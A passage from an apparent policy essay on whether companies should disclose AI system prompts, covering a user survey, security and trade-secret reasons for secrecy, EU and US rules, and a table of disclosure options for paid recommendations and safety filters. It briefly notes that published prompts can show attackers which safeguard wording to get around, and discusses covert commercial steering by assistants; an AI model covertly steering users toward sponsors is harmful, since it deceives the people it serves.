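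They then surveyed the 109 people mentioned earlier. Each person saw real instructions on three of the seven topics, with product names removed, and rated their comfort with them from 1 (very comfortable) to 5 (very uncomfortable). People were most comfortable with safety instructions, which averaged 1.76. They were least comfortable with instructions that gave the AI a role, though the average of 2.39 was still on the comfortable side of the midpoint. One participant thought it "weird" to treat the AI as a role player, and another wanted to know who had assigned the role.

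People could be comfortable with a kind of instruction and still see risks in it. When participants divided 100 points among possible risks of instructions about communication style, they gave an average of 22.9 to biased answers and 18.5 to restricted user control. Asked about risks in general, one person feared that companies would make the AI give answers "that would benefit the companies". The bakery owner would have the same complaint about Tallybook, but the survey didn't ask how people felt about paid recommendations.

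Of the participants, 68% definitely wanted transparency, 21% said it depended on the situation and 11% didn't want it. Those who said it depended mentioned legal, medical and financial advice, and refusals they couldn't understand. Some thought routine requests didn't need it. Participants chose an average of 3.4 moments for disclosure, most often first use (60%), system updates (55%) and any visit to the settings (55%).

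Participants wanted different amounts of detail at different moments. In the settings, 47% of choices were for the complete prompt, and at the start of a new chat, 39% were for a summary. Overall, the complete prompt got 27% and a summary 23%. The 27% looks more like a share of choices than a share of participants, as Neumann and colleagues describe it, because people chose a format separately for each moment.

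About 79% also wanted some influence over the instructions, though only 8% wanted to edit them freely. More people preferred to set preferences without writing a prompt (20%), choose from ready-made options (15%) or let the system adapt to them (14%). One participant didn't want to "act as a developer for the AI".

When people could choose which topics to see, they most often picked safety and compliance (20.5%) and answer quality (20.2%). Safety instructions are also the ones a company has the best reason to keep partly secret. Participants seemed to recognise the conflict, since 57% accepted that publishing prompts could help people misuse the system.

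The survey is small, and its participants were English speakers recruited online, more than half of them from the UK or the US. Sampling error alone could shift the 89% who wanted at least some transparency by about 6 percentage points either way, and only about 47 people rated each topic. A more serious limitation is that participants could ask for transparency without having to deal with any inconvenience it might cause. The survey explained system prompts and offered ten ready-made reasons for wanting to see them, but nobody had to read a whole prompt or repeatedly dismiss the same notice. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, not behaviour. A company can use the results to decide where to put information, then count how many people open it.

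### Reasons for withholding

Companies most often cite security as their reason for keeping prompts secret. A published prompt can show attackers which wording to get around. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported that some in the industry gave this warning when Anthropic began publishing its prompts in 2024. It also reported the view that publication didn't significantly increase the threat. Attackers often have the text already. The most popular public collection of prompts that Neumann and colleagues used had 65,900 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub. Secrecy may therefore hide a prompt from ordinary customers more effectively than from attackers.

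The argument for withholding text from a published prompt is stronger when the text is part of a safeguard, such as the doctor app's list of names to delete. The company can publish the rest and mark the gap with a note such as "We have removed a list of protected names here." Readers then know that something is missing and which rule covers it.

Trade secrets are a reason to withhold an instruction's clever wording, but not its purpose. A rival would gain little from learning that an assistant is meant to be good at tax questions, or that Tallybook pays for recommendations. The amount Tallybook pays can stay private.

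The length of system prompts makes them hard to read. The nine Anthropic prompts in the collection averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and 30 prompts from AI tools averaged more than 19,000 characters. This length justifies adding a summary but not withholding the full text, because one journalist or researcher who reads it can tell everyone else. Neumann and colleagues suggest a short guide to the prompt's main priorities, with the complete text in the settings.

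Notices shown in the moment are short, but customers may stop reading them, and Gausen and colleagues point out that how well on-screen labels work also depends on where they are placed. A company that attaches a notice about its cheerful tone to every answer may teach customers to ignore the notice about a sponsor. It should save notices for steering that might change what the customer does next.

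### The legal minimum

Most rules that companies have to follow in December 2026 are narrower than the publicity tests or about something else. Four are especially relevant, and two of those are in the EU's AI Act.

**Article 50 of the AI Act** mainly concerns disclosing the presence of AI. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires deepfakes to be disclosed and AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. The proposal did not change the chatbot duty. A company relying on the extra time should check the final text.

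A provider can obey Article 50 without mentioning its system prompt. Gausen and colleagues say the Act gives little guidance on what reliable disclosure looks like in a live conversation. Even a prominent label may do little to reduce the effect of steering, as the experiment with campaign chatbots showed.

Article 5 covers only the worst hidden steering. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that tricks people into ruinous investments might meet all these conditions. A hospital corridor meets none of them, and a push toward a mediocre accounting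 program probably wouldn't cause significant enough harm. The article makes no exception for companies that disclose what they are doing.

The **Digital Services Act**, another EU law, requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that chooses or ranks what users see, and any options for changing those parameters. This requirement covers hidden ranking at the level of published policy. But the law defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public. X fits that definition when it ranks posts, while a stand-alone assistant that answers users privately fits it poorly.

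A US **executive order of July 2025** on "woke AI" covers language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. Neumann and colleagues cite the order as a mandate to disclose system prompts. The order requires less than that, because vendors can comply by disclosing such judgments through the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to obtain basic documentation, such as a usage policy and a model or system card, and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies can ask for more when they need it.

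| Rule | Does it reach hidden steering? | What disclosure does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | No, apart from marks and labels on AI-generated content | That an AI is present or made the content |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, if it is manipulative or deceptive and likely to cause significant harm | None, because it bans the practice |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, for ranking on online platforms | The main parameters, in the terms and conditions |
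| US order of July 2025 | Yes, for ideological judgments in models sold to federal agencies | Enough for the judgments to be readily accessible to users |

None of the four requires a company to show its system prompt to the public. Ordinary consumer law may matter more for Tallybook. EU law already forbids traders from hiding that someone paid for a higher place in search results, and the policy the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 would treat some unexpected steering as deception.

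### Choosing a form of disclosure

The company should first ask whether it could defend the steering. If it couldn't, it should stop. If it could, the decision to disclose depends mostly on whether knowing about the steering would change what a user does next, and whether disclosure would help someone get around a safeguard.

"Evasion" should mean only the second of these. A bakery owner who learns about the sponsor and buys a different program is just making a decision. The company may lose money, but it can't count that loss as a security risk.

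| Steering | Would knowing change what the user does next? | Risk of evasion | Publish for everyone | Show in the moment | Keep for auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style instruction | Seldom | Low | Full wording and a log of changes | Nothing, but offer a setting | Nothing |
| Diversity rewrite | Often, if she wanted something specific | Low | The rule, the mix and the reason | The rewritten prompt, with a way to change it | Nothing, though outside tests are useful |
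| Paid recommendation | Yes | None | The policy and the list of sponsors | Who paid and what the assistant does in return | Contracts and sales data |
| Safety filter | Yes, if it stops an honest request | High | The rule, with examples | That it applied, the category and how to appeal | Detection methods, thresholds and missed cases |

A company that tells its assistant to keep answers under 150 words and sound cheerful can publish that instruction word for word and add a setting for longer answers. It doesn't need a notice, because anyone can see that an answer is short. But it should check that the word limit doesn't make the assistant leave out warnings or drawbacks, since the instruction would then affect more than style. xAI's instruction that Grok match the tone of a post also looked like a matter of style, but it affected the substance of Grok's replies.

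**For the diversity rewrite**, the doctor app's help page could say: "If you don't describe a person, we vary age, sex and ethnicity. Anything you specify comes first." It should also state the mix the company chose and why. A button under each picture can show the rewritten prompt and let the user edit it, which helps the person who wanted a picture of her elderly father without interrupting everyone else. Outside testers can try requests with historical settings, where Google's rule went wrong. If the company sells the app to a US agency and the order applies, the button and help page would also help make the choice readily accessible.

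A paid recommendation needs the most prominent notice, placed right beside it: "Tallybook pays us. We instruct the assistant to mention it first." Almost no customers would see a line in the terms of service when choosing a product. Even a clear label may not be enough, since the chatbot in the book experiment kept most of its influence despite the "Sponsored" labels. The company should therefore forbid the assistant from playing down rivals and have it compare Tallybook with at least two of them on price and features. If the company expects customers to object once they understand the arrangement, it should reconsider the deal rather than hide the notice.

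Evasion justifies secrecy for only one of the four, the safety filter, and for only part of it. The doctor app's developer can announce that the app removes real people's names to prevent false endorsements, and can have it tell users when it has done so. The developer should show the list of names and the matching method only to auditors, who can check that the list contains only what the rule allows. The log can record when the rule changed without giving the new thresholds. Anthropic's reversal on Claude Fable 5 suggests that customers will accept a visible restriction more readily than an answer the company has quietly weakened.

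The doctor app uses one rewriter for the corridor, the variety and the names, so its button has to combine two rows of the table. The button can show the added words in full and put a marker where a name was that reads "We removed a real person's name. If it is yours, apply here."
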